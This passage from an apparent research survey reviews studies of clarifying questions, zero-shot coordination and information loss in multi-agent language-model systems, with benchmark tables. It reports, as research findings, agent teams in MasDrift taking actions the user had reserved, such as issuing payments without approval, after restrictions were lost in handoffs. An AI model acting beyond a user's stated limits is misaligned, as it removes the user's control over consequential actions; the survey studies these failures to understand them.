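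The goals must also not depend on how the game goes. Suppose there are three goals but the teacher has only two signals, and an adversary picks each goal after studying the play so far. The adversary can hold the pair to an average of half a point per round, while the best fixed code would have earned at least two thirds, so the pair loses at least a sixth of a point per round however long it plays. People's goals may well change in response to the help they get, even though people don't choose them to defeat an assistant.

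### Partners from another training run

Agents often have to work with partners they haven't trained with. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination and test it by pairing agents from separate training runs. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that the designers may agree on a training method but not on the random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run.

Woodward and colleagues suggested training each learner with a population of partners. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, tested this idea with agents that communicate by drawing. The sender sees a picture, such as a handwritten digit, and draws a few straight lines. The receiver then picks, from ten pictures, the one that shows the same kind of thing. Kim trained several groups separately and then paired senders from one group with receivers from another. The larger the groups, the better these senders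 and receivers understood each other. In larger groups, drawings also varied more within each group, differed less between groups, and looked more like the pictures. An agent with many partners can't rely on one partner's quirks, so it relies on resemblance instead. The remedy may work less well for codes made of movements, because a movement such as a step to the left doesn't resemble an object such as a lemon.

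*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of kitchens in which one agent sees the recipe and the other has to find out what it is. In the first type, the informed agent can press a button that displays the recipe, for a small penalty. In the second, there is no button, but both agents learn whether each delivered dish was correct. The third has neither the button nor this feedback, so the informed agent has to show the recipe by starting to cook it. The table gives average scores for the simpler kitchen of each type, first with the agent's training partner and then with an unfamiliar agent trained by the same method.

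| How the agents developed | Button | Delivery feedback | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with one partner | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| One partner, more varied starting situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Training with a population | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 | 198 / 191 |
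| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 | 200 / 196 |

Agents that trained with one partner avoided the button's penalty by inventing signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With strangers, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Other-Play swaps the ingredients' labels at random during training so that arbitrary codes stop working, but it helped only a little. The population in this test was small, and its agents did poorly even with their own partners.

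Besides relying on private codes, agents can fail with strangers because strangers lead them into situations they have never practised. This was much of the problem in Gessler and colleagues' third kitchen, where the score with strangers rose from 36 to 112 when training episodes started from a wider range of situations, with no change of partners. It may also explain some of the wrong guesses in Woodward and colleagues' study with people.

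The last two rows come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), in which Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave a language model the rules of the kitchen and two hours to write a program for each role. The model could test its programs only with each other, but it was told to make them work with programs from separate runs. The programs scored nearly as well with those from other runs as with their own partners. When the button was available, they scored lower with their own partners than agents with private codes did, probably in part because using it lost them points.

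In the kitchens with delivery feedback, the programs develop a code during the game. One cook starts with 17 possible interpretations of its partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing, and updates its belief in each after deliveries. Its partner keeps its signals fixed, so the pair has a stable teacher and an adaptive learner, as in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' theory. In another program, the informed agent changes its signal up to four times per game, if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the cook starts with the wrong ingredient. Some cooks treat a signal change during cooking as a correction and put the unwanted dish aside.

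The objective made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximize the score with their own partner instead, the more capable models wrote programs that did better together but lost more with strangers. A capable model can therefore design either a code that only its partner understands or one that strangers can follow. Weaker models' programs did much worse with strangers even with the right objective. In the simpler kitchen with delivery feedback, programs by GPT-5.6 Luna averaged only 8 points with strangers.

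The models may also share habits from similar training text, such as using left for the first of two recipes, which would make strangers easier to understand. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models remembered the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the benchmark's six kitchens, and programs from separate runs also worked well together in two new kitchens. Memorized solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but shared habits remain possible. People might not have the same habits, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the programs would work well with people.

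## Language-model agents given incomplete instructions

The programs in the cooking game had all the rules of the kitchen and lacked only the recipe. A person instructing a language-model agent may leave out much more, often without noticing. But unlike most of the learners described so far, the agent can ask about anything in ordinary language.

### Removing the details from a coding problem

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well coding agents use this ability. It starts with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had already checked that each report contained enough information to fix the problem. A fix succeeds if it passes the project's tests.

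GPT-4o rewrote each report as a summary too vague to solve the problem from. The summaries kept about 18 percent of a report's words on average and omitted most code excerpts and error messages. One describes a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 but doesn't name the method. Real reports that lack information usually contain more technical detail, so the test is harsher than ordinary use.

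Each agent worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** the original report and the developers' discussion of it.
- **Hidden:** only the summary, with no chance to ask.
- **Interaction:** the summary, and an instruction to ask for the missing details in at most three exchanges.

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the original report, the discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. It answered only from these, and replied that it didn't have the information if they didn't contain the answer.

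All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions, with improvements of up to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate with full information, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80 percent, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 percent. These figures are shares of the full success rate, not of the loss that the questions made good. An agent that solves 30 percent of problems from summaries, 40 percent with questions and 50 percent with full reports would score 80 percent on this measure, although it recovered only half of what it had lost. (The paper is inconsistent about Sonnet 4's success rate with questions. The text gives 41.8 percent, but one of the tables implies about 62 percent.)

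Being told which files to change helped some agents much more than others. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13 percent of problems when it had asked for this information and 5 percent when it hadn't. Qwen 3 Coder tended to search for the files again even after the user had named them, and solved slightly fewer problems with the information than without it. The models chose when to ask, so differences in problem difficulty may explain part of these results. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

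### How often agents ask

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full report or the summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. They told the agent to ask if anything was unclear in a neutral prompt, and that success depended on having all the details in a stronger one. The table shows how often the agents asked.

| Model | Neutral, summary | Neutral, full report | Strong, summary | Strong, full report |
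|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Encouraging Llama to ask made it ask more often, but equally often whether or not information was missing. Only Sonnet 4 asked about most of the summaries and few of the full reports under both prompts that mentioned questions. Sonnet 4 was the newer of the two Sonnet models, but Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good at coding, never asked.

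In *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from October 2026, agents still asked questions in only 4.9 percent of runs where the task lacked a constraint. They asked more often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, and their questions addressed 37.0 percent of the recoverable failures with a missing goal but only 12.7 percent with an ambiguous one. Agents may ask less when a goal is ambiguous because it still gives them something to act on. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), an agent that lacked a sorting rule similarly picked the wrong box without asking for the rule.

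### Finding the intended task

An agent can fail a coding task because it misunderstood the request or because it couldn't write the code. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, separates these two causes. An assistant talks with a simulated user for up to 15 turns, then commits to one interpretation of what the user wants, without having to carry out the task. In one example, the user wants a particular toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy".

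After each turn, the researchers asked the assistant, in a separate conversation, to rank 15 candidate tasks. The list always included the right task, so a random guess would be correct 6.7 percent of the time. When users began with vague requests like this one, the 14 models on average put the right task first in 22 percent of shopping tasks, 28 percent of professional tasks and 32 percent of command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 usually committed within about two turns and got 13, 22 and 25 percent right, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the command-line tasks, with 61 percent. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so these results may understate what the models can do.

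Fifty people took the assistant's role in a smaller test, which used five products and more specific opening requests, so its results aren't comparable with the averages above. The people got 48 percent right, the median model about 25 percent, and the best model, GLM-5.1, 37 percent. The standard errors are 7 points for the people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Results also varied widely by product. Most models identified the dog treats nearly every time, while people did so two times in three. Almost no model ever identified the travel mug.

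In a follow-up test, Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the human participants' conversations, and the median model's accuracy rose from 25 to 49.5 percent. The models could work out the task from good questions and answers, but their own questions hadn't drawn out the information.

Ability at the tasks themselves explained only part of this skill, accounting for 43 percent of the differences in how highly the models ranked the right task on professional work and 50 percent on command-line tasks. On shopping tasks, all 14 models did about equally well once they knew what the user wanted, but their accuracy at finding that out ranged from 8 to 54 percent. Qwen3.5 35B was the most accurate, while the much larger Qwen3.5 397B got 24 percent. Neither this study nor *Ambig-SWE* tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the models that wrote cooperative programs for the kitchens, so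 they don't show whether the latest models ask better questions.

### Listing and ranking possible goals

In the Stanford test, the researchers supplied the list of candidates, but an agent at work has to write its own. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to cover this. It replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals in ordinary language, which can change during the conversation. For example, a user may start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then rule out dairy.

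Their method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses a language model for each step:

1. Propose sets of goals that fit the conversation, including goals the user has only implied.
2. Remove sets that have become unlikely or irrelevant.
3. Compare the remaining sets in pairs and judge which is more likely. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. In a tie, both get a win if they are equally likely, or a loss if they are equally unlikely.
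4. Act on the sets with the highest share of win points, or ask about the uncertain ones.

A set that wins three comparisons, ties one as equally likely and loses one gets seven win points and two loss points, for a score of 0.78. The scores don't have to sum to one, so several sets can score 0.78 at once, and the scores aren't beliefs in the usual sense. The first version of the method, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), used Bayesian inference over the candidate goals instead.

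Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while a model asked for the most likely candidate picked it about 60 percent of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison got only 33 percent of the questions right, compared with 37 percent when the model answered directly. Ranking goals well doesn't help if the right one is missing, as with the learner at the junctions, whose candidate goals never included the coin.

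In longer tests with a shopping assistant, a household robot and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that kept no list of goals, but it cost slightly more per round. This is weak evidence, because the best of several versions may do well by luck. Language models also played the users and did most of the grading, though human graders ranked the methods similarly in a small check.

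The set of possibilities is much easier to handle in the game Battleship. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), Grand, Pepe and colleagues at MIT and Harvard studied a cooperative version in which one player can't see the ships and must decide whether to fire or to question a partner who can see them. Their method samples many boards that fit everything seen so far. A language model proposes several questions, and a program works out the answer to each one on every sampled board. The player then asks the question with the highest information gain. An accurate answer gives 1 bit if it would be "yes" on 500 of 1,000 boards, but only 0.47 bits on average if it would be "yes" on 100.

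This, together with similar calculations for choosing shots and answering questions, raised the win rate of Llama 4 Scout, a small model, from 8 to 82 percent against people and from 0 to 67 percent against GPT-5, at about 1 percent of GPT-5's cost. The game's rules define every possible board, so the true one is always among the possibilities. An agent can't sample the possible meanings of a request like "something to keep him busy" as reliably, because no rules define them.

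### Rewarding questions that help

Researchers can also train a model to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present CIGAsk, a method that rewards a model for its final answer, the usefulness of each question, and its decision whether to ask. They tested it on question answering, not on tasks where an agent takes actions. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the source table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019, so a useful question is which year the user means.

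CIGAsk scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply).

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. Li and colleagues multiply the gain by 0.3, so the question scores 0.33. A vague question that gets an uninformative reply scores close to zero. Unlike expected information gain, this score uses the actual reply and the known correct answer, so it is available only during training.

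The third part of the reward depends on whether the dataset labels the user's request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model gives probability p to the request being ambiguous, the expected value of this part of the reward is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) if it asks and −0.3p if it doesn't. Asking is better when p is above 1/3, so the model can get a higher expected reward by asking even when the request is probably clear.

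Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o simulating the user, then tested it on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Reward during training | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the penalties and bonus for asking | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
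| Without the score for each question | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The penalties and bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and scoring each question made its questions more useful. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable. Without training, the model scored 0.312 when it answered directly.

The model still asked many needless questions. Only 16 percent of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, and if the test set has the same share, about six in ten of the model's questions were about requests that were already clear. The same training made Gemma 2 9B much more selective. It asked for clarification on 81.3 percent of ambiguous requests and 3.1 percent of clear ones, and its answer score was 0.774.

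### Questions after a failed action

An agent that uses tools may discover what its instructions leave out only when an action fails. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small second model, the clarifier, that receives the result of each tool call and decides whether to question the user. They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

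The clarifier's reward is similar to the gain in CIGAsk, but it measures how much the exchange raises the probability of the user's whole goal, averaged over the words that describe it. Asking nothing earns zero, and an irrelevant exchange tends to earn less than zero because it makes the goal harder to predict. The reward has no separate penalty for needless questions. The researchers also trained a clarifier to ask questions that another language model judged to be good. That version did worse than no clarifier, with 13.2 percent of tasks completed, compared with 15.4 percent.

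The trained clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions per task. The gain was larger on the airline tasks (5.4 points) than on the shop tasks (1.4 points), although all the training data came from the shop. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the 5.4-point gain amounts to fewer than three additional completed tasks per agent. One agent, Qwen3 8B, completed 15.4 percent of tasks without the user's full goal and only 18 percent with it, so missing information explains few of the failures of an agent like this.

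The two methods also differ in which model calculates the probabilities. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, so that the reward reflects what that model has learned from the exchange. Li and colleagues use a fixed copy, because otherwise the score changes as the model does. When they used the model being trained instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. But Deng and colleagues' reward rose steadily during training, so the problem may depend on the task or other details of the method.

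### Two kinds of doubt

The CoinRun agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next action, but this uncertainty was little guide to whether it had the right goal. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tries to separate uncertainty about the action from uncertainty about the request, without any training. At each step, the agent is prompted to rate how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1, and separately how confident it is in its next action. If it rates incompleteness at 0.5 or more, it must ask for clarification. For example, a shopping agent should have low confidence in its action when it has many similar shirts to choose from, and should rate the request as incomplete when it doesn't know which colour the user wants.

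Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in an online shop and a simulated household, then scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks that led to a question. Averaged over five models, F1 was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence rating, and about 0.21 higher than when the agent also kept its past ratings in memory. But results varied widely between models. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked questions on 83 percent of incomplete requests, and GPT-5.1 on only 11 percent.

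Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks. Average success across all the benchmarks, some of which had complete instructions, was 27.0 percent with the two ratings and 28.6 percent with the single one. The difference is small, but one might have expected an improvement, since the agents received the complete goal whenever they asked about an incomplete task. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action.

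### Practice with a simulated user

An agent's best response to doubt also depends on how much the user minds being asked. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the assistant can ask a question, give one answer or give several answers for different meanings of the request. Its reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer).

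The assistant receives α and β with each request. It should ask a question if the answer would raise its expected accuracy by more than α, which is the value-of-information rule from the two boxes. On ambiguous requests in PACIFIC, always asking raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10.4 points, from 52.3 to 62.7 out of 100. Ignoring answer length, a question was therefore worth asking on average at a penalty of 2 points but not at 20.

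The assistant and the simulated user both started as Gemma 2 9B, but the researchers trained only the assistant. For each request and each pair of penalties, they simulated many conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that used that sequence. They repeated this three times. Because the simulated user didn't change, the two models couldn't develop a private code, though the assistant could adapt to the user's habits.

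The trained assistant scored 65.7 on ambiguous requests in PACIFIC, better than either always asking or never asking. It asked less as the penalty for asking, α, rose, even at values it hadn't seen in training. The untrained model didn't adjust properly to the penalty, and on another set of questions it asked more often as the penalty rose. The trained assistant asked about 43 percent of ambiguous requests, compared with 81 percent for CIGAsk on the same base model. The 43 percent includes cases where the penalty was too high for asking to be worthwhile, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the trained assistant was worse at recognizing ambiguity.

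### Users who know exactly what they want

In nearly all these experiments, the user is a program that knows the goal and answers immediately. Asking questions may be less useful than these results suggest when the user is a person, who can be undecided, busy or wrong about what they need.

Some researchers made the simulated user less helpful. Deng and colleagues' user gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because a clarifier that got useful answers to generic questions would never learn to ask better ones. Li and colleagues' user also asks the model to be more specific when a question is vague, but both users still know the answer.

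Training can suffer when the simulated user's replies are unreliable. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the user, and its replies matched what the user was supposed to want in only one of the eight cases checked. The assistant trained with the smaller model asked about only 46 percent of ambiguous requests, and its answer score fell to 0.677.

Dai and colleagues tested assistants with real users as well. Three models identified the right task 40.9 percent of the time with people and 42.0 percent with the simulated user. The participants were describing tasks they had already completed, so this result supports the simulation for people who know what they want but doesn't cover people who are still deciding. Dai and colleagues also found that changing how the simulated user reveals its goal materially affected the scores.

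### Asking for an example

None of these studies gives the agent a separate way to request a demonstration, although the agents in *Ambig-SWE* could ask for an example in words. In the problem with the unnamed method, both Claude Sonnet models asked which method failed and requested a byte string that caused the failure. The simulated user named the method but couldn't provide a byte string because the original report didn't contain one. A real user might have run the program again and copied the input.

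*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to combining the two kinds of evidence, since its method infers goals from both what a person does and what they say. An agent that could also request actions might help people who find it easier to show what they want than to describe it. For example, someone who can't state a sorting rule could still put a few objects into the right boxes, and the agent could choose objects that its candidate rules would put in different boxes. Merker and colleagues' robot already makes requests of this kind, but only about a short list of features.

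## Clarifying questions between language-model agents

A language-model agent that works directly for a user can reread the request and ask what the user meant. In a team, a manager agent often splits the request into parts and writes instructions for other agents, which never see the original request. The manager is a learner when it reads the request and a teacher when it writes the instructions, but unlike the teachers described so far, it may not know the goal.

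*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives teams of agents ordinary office tasks. In one, a user wants supplier payments checked and prepared, but not issued until the user approves them. Suppose the manager tells a payments agent to "process this month's supplier payments". This instruction allows the agent to issue payments without the user's approval, but it doesn't look ambiguous, so the agent has no reason to ask for clarification.

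### What a handoff leaves out

Xu and colleagues ran 600 tasks of this kind with five models. In 0.4 percent of tasks, a single agent took an action that the user had reserved. The rate was 11.7 percent for teams with managers and 19.8 percent for teams with three layers of managers. Team size alone doesn't explain the increase, because networks of up to eight agents without a manager averaged below 1 percent. More than 70 percent of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the manager restated the request.

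When one agent hands off work to another by summarizing a conversation, the summary tends to keep facts and drop the conditions attached to them. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) scored how well summaries preserved restrictions such as "for the scheduler only", from 0 (not at all) to 1 (word for word). Ordinary summaries scored about 0.80. With a limit of 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, although nearly all the facts survived. The receiving agent can't see the original conversation, so it can't recover a restriction that the summary leaves out. A single agent that saw every restriction still disclosed private information fairly often, so handoffs aren't the only problem.

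Agents also lose facts that they discover along the way. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, simulated a bank's customer checks. In one case, a customer has the same name as someone on a list of politically exposed people, but their dates of birth and nationalities show that they are different people. If the agent that discovers this omits it from its summary, the agent that makes the decision refers an innocent customer for investigation.

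Li and Wang counted how many such facts were lost over two handoffs. With Qwen2.5-32B, a fixed chain of three agents lost 9 of 16, and a manager with subagents lost 22 of 26. With GPT-4.1-mini, the chain lost 1 of 30 and the manager setup lost 1 of 18. A single agent, which had no handoffs to make, lost none. The counts are small, the customer followed a script, and the scoring looked for particular terms in the summaries, so it may have missed paraphrases. The study shows that facts disappear, but since only 8 of the 596 runs handled the whole case correctly, it doesn't show that keeping those facts would have been enough to handle the case.

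In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a team of agents makes a final decision that breaks one of the user's requirements. One agent reads the request and briefs two workers and a "merger", which combines their proposals. Without any attacker, teams running on Qwen3-8B broke a requirement in 62.5 percent of cases when the briefing was free text and 56.2 percent when it was JSON, a structured data format. With three stronger models, teams given JSON briefings broke a requirement in 0 to 8.3 percent of cases. When another model shortened the briefing to 120 words, the Qwen3-8B teams' violation rate rose to 75 percent with free text but stayed at 56.2 percent with JSON.

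Lost requirements explain only some of these failures. When Chen and colleagues gave the Qwen3-8B team a perfect list of requirements and had a program check its decisions against the list, the team found an acceptable decision in 60.4 percent of cases and gave up in the rest.

### A module that checks each message

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a module that inspects every message between two agents before delivery. Its input is the message, the sender and receiver, some recent context, and either the user's request or the part of the request being worked on. AgentAsk decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to ask.

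One example starts from a word problem. A book has 120 pages, and a student reads a third of it on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. How many pages are left?

1. An agent takes a quarter of the whole book for Tuesday. It adds 40 and 30 and prepares to report that 50 pages are left.
2. AgentAsk holds the message and asks whether "one quarter" refers to what remained after Monday.
3. The agent recalculates. A quarter of 80 is 20, so 60 pages are left.
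4. The corrected message goes to the next agent, which never sees the wrong number.

The question nearly states the answer, which the agent could have found by rereading the problem. AgentAsk can question other agents but not the user, so it works best when one of the agents already has the information.

To decide what the module should look for, Lin and colleagues had annotators examine 824 logs of agents working together. They sorted the errors into four types. The last column of the table shows how often one question was enough in later tests.

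| Error | Share in the audit | Example | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted content | 36.8% | Tuesday's quarter is taken from the whole book | 75.4% |
| Missing data | 29.1% | A plan for a program doesn't cover empty input | 82.5% |
| Drifting references | 27.3% | "20 less than her first round" becomes 20 less than someone else's | 58.3% |
| Wrong skills | 6.8% | An economist agent handles a task that needs an engineer | 49.5% |

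These types describe what is wrong with a message, which may or may not involve a misunderstanding of the goal. Missing data concerns the goal if the missing item is something the user asked for, such as a budget, but not if it is a number another agent was supposed to look up. Drifting references concern the goal if the agents disagree about which file the user meant. Miscalculated sums and lack of skill usually don't concern the goal.

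Lin and colleagues file some misunderstandings of the goal under other kinds of error. One problem asks for the combined number of cups of water, cups of flour and teaspoons of salt in a recipe. An agent converts the 8 teaspoons into a sixth of a cup and answers 26⅙ instead of 34. The paper classes this as corrupted content, although the conversion is correct and the agent misread what the user wanted. In another problem, "How long has the tree grown" means how many metres, but an agent answers "2 years", and the paper classes this under wrong skills. The audit's percentages therefore don't measure what share of the errors concerned the goal.

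### Teaching the module when to ask

AgentAsk learns in two stages. In the imitation stage, a stronger model labels each logged message with an error type or "none". For each error, it also chooses whether to ask the sender or the receiver and writes a short question. A small model, Qwen3-4B, learns how to ask from these demonstrations by learning to reproduce the stronger model's choices.

The logs can't show what would have happened without a question, or with a different one. In the reinforcement stage, the module therefore practises on live teams and receives four kinds of reward:

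- **Usefulness.** A question earns +1 if the message needs no further question and −1 if it does. Staying silent earns 0.
- **Restraint.** The module loses points for each recent question beyond the first.
- **Format.** A correctly formatted output earns a small bonus.
- **Final answer.** The team's success earns a reward that counts for more as training goes on.

A question with probability p of settling the matter earns an average usefulness reward of p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above one half. The penalty for recent questions raises that threshold. Asking nothing earns 0 even when the message is wrong, so only the reward for the final answer gives the module an incentive to catch errors it would otherwise miss.

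Training the module only on final answers helped little. On a set of programming problems, one team solved 79.0 percent without the module, 79.7 percent with a module trained this way, and 83.6 percent with one trained on all four rewards.

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing agent frameworks and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The next table covers the three frameworks for which they report every version. The gains are averages over five benchmarks.

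| Model that asks the questions | Gain in accuracy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no special training | 0.8 to 1.1 points | 14 to 19% |
| GPT-5, no special training | 4.4 to 4.7 points | 18 to 44% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 0.3 to 0.5 points | About 5% |
| Qwen3-4B, both stages | 3.3 to 3.5 points | 3 to 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, both stages | 0.3 to 0.6 points | About 5% |

The paper's summary combines results from two models when it reports gains of up to 4.69 percent with less than 10 percent added cost and delay. The 4.69-point gain came from GPT-5, which cost much more. The low cost came from the trained Qwen3-4B, which gained at most 3.45 points on average and slowed some runs by up to 19 percent. That gain is still good for such a small model, and nearly all of it came from the reinforcement stage, so learning when a question helps mattered more than learning what questions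 look like. The same training did little for Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests that the method depends heavily on the model.

All five benchmarks use fully specified problems with known answers. The gains show that agents catch mistakes by questioning each other, but no test required an agent to find out something only the user knew.

### Counting the failure to ask

The audit counts only faults in messages as errors, while a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues also counts faults in how the receiving agent responds. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the taxonomy draws on more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven frameworks and lists 14 ways agent teams fail, grouped into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. One of the failures between agents is going ahead despite ambiguity instead of asking for clarification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*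 (2026) uses the taxonomy to classify its own agents' failures and reports 6.8 percent for this failure and 0.8 percent for withholding information.

These figures aren't comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, because the two schemes can classify the same error differently. If a manager forgets to mention the budget and a worker guesses it, the audit would classify the error as missing data, while Cemri and colleagues' scheme could classify it as a failure to ask. An annotator is also unlikely to fault a worker for not asking when the message looked complete, as it did to the payments agent. The 6.8 percent figure may therefore leave out many cases where a question would have helped.

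In a debate, every agent sees the original question, but the group can still settle on a wrong reading of it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 94.9 percent, the agents failed to recover from an error, and 83.4 percent involved a faulty consensus, such as agreeing too early. The researchers also examined 500 successful debates, of which 91.2 percent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent. The groups differed most in how often a wrong framing persisted through the discussion, which happened in 60 percent of failed debates and 8 percent of successful ones.

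Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. When two agents have misread the same text in the same way, a question from one to the other may only make both more confident.

### Letting specialists question the user

In *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a manager agent passes each user request to one of five specialist agents, which handle restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. The manager and the specialists can all question the user directly. In the experiments, the user is another language model with a list of things to book.

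In one example, the user asks for a restaurant table on Friday at 8 pm. The manager agent asks how many people are coming, since any booking needs that, and passes the request on. The restaurant specialist asks about cuisine, looks up what is free at that time, and offers three Italian restaurants. The manager couldn't have offered that choice because it has no access to the restaurant database. A specialist often discovers what information is missing only after it starts work, when it may be several handoffs away from anyone who knows the answer.

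Acikgoz and colleagues ran 1,000 test conversations five times with each arrangement.

| Who can question the user | Success, best run | Success, average | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.5% | 53.7% | 6.53 |
| Specialists | 55.6% | 54.9% | 5.53 |
| Manager | 57.1% | 55.5% | 5.11 |
| Both | 62.3% | 58.4% | 4.86 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 54.5 to 62.3 percent, compares the best of five runs in each case. On average, success rose by 4.7 points, more than the combined gains from the two partial arrangements (3.0 points), although the averages are uncertain by up to about a point. Questions also shortened the conversations, because the agents collected the details early instead of making a wrong booking and correcting it.

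The improvement depended on which questions the agents asked. When Acikgoz and colleagues removed the manager's instructions for handling vague requests but kept its other questions, average success fell to 52.2 percent, slightly below the result with no questions. In about 1 percent of conversations, an agent kept repeating a question and the simulated user kept giving the same reply.

The specialists in MAC can easily ask the user questions, but a worker under several layers of managers may not be able to. Neither Acikgoz and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues compared asking an intermediate agent with asking the user.

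### How agent protocols carry a question

Agents from different developers need a shared format for asking each other questions. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, one agent sends another a task and tracks the task's status. If the second agent lacks something it needs, it can set the status to "input required" and attach a question. The task then pauses until the first agent replies.

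The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Its June 2025 specification added elicitation, which lets a tool request information while it is running. A booking tool, for example, can send the application a form for the travel dates. The application shows the form to the user, who can fill it in, decline or cancel.

A2A and elicitation give agents a way to ask questions, but neither ensures that whoever replies knows the answer. An A2A question goes to the previous agent in the chain, which may know no more about the goal than the agent asking. That previous agent can mark its own task "input required" and pass the question up, but it can also answer the question itself. Elicitation is meant to reach a person, but the reply doesn't identify who filled in the form.

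This is harder to control when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that failures between such agents may be beyond any single organisation's controls. A specialist agent at another company may have contact with the user only through the agent that gave it the task.

### When the question should go back to its source

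The two boxes show how a confident intermediate agent can do harm. Suppose the user wants one box opened, but the request only hints at which, so the manager gives the left box a probability of 0.6. It tells a worker to open the correct box and passes on the same hint, so the worker also starts at 0.6. When the worker asks which box is correct, the manager answers "left", its best guess. The answer contains no new information, but a worker that assumes the manager is right 95 percent of the time updates its belief to

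0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97.

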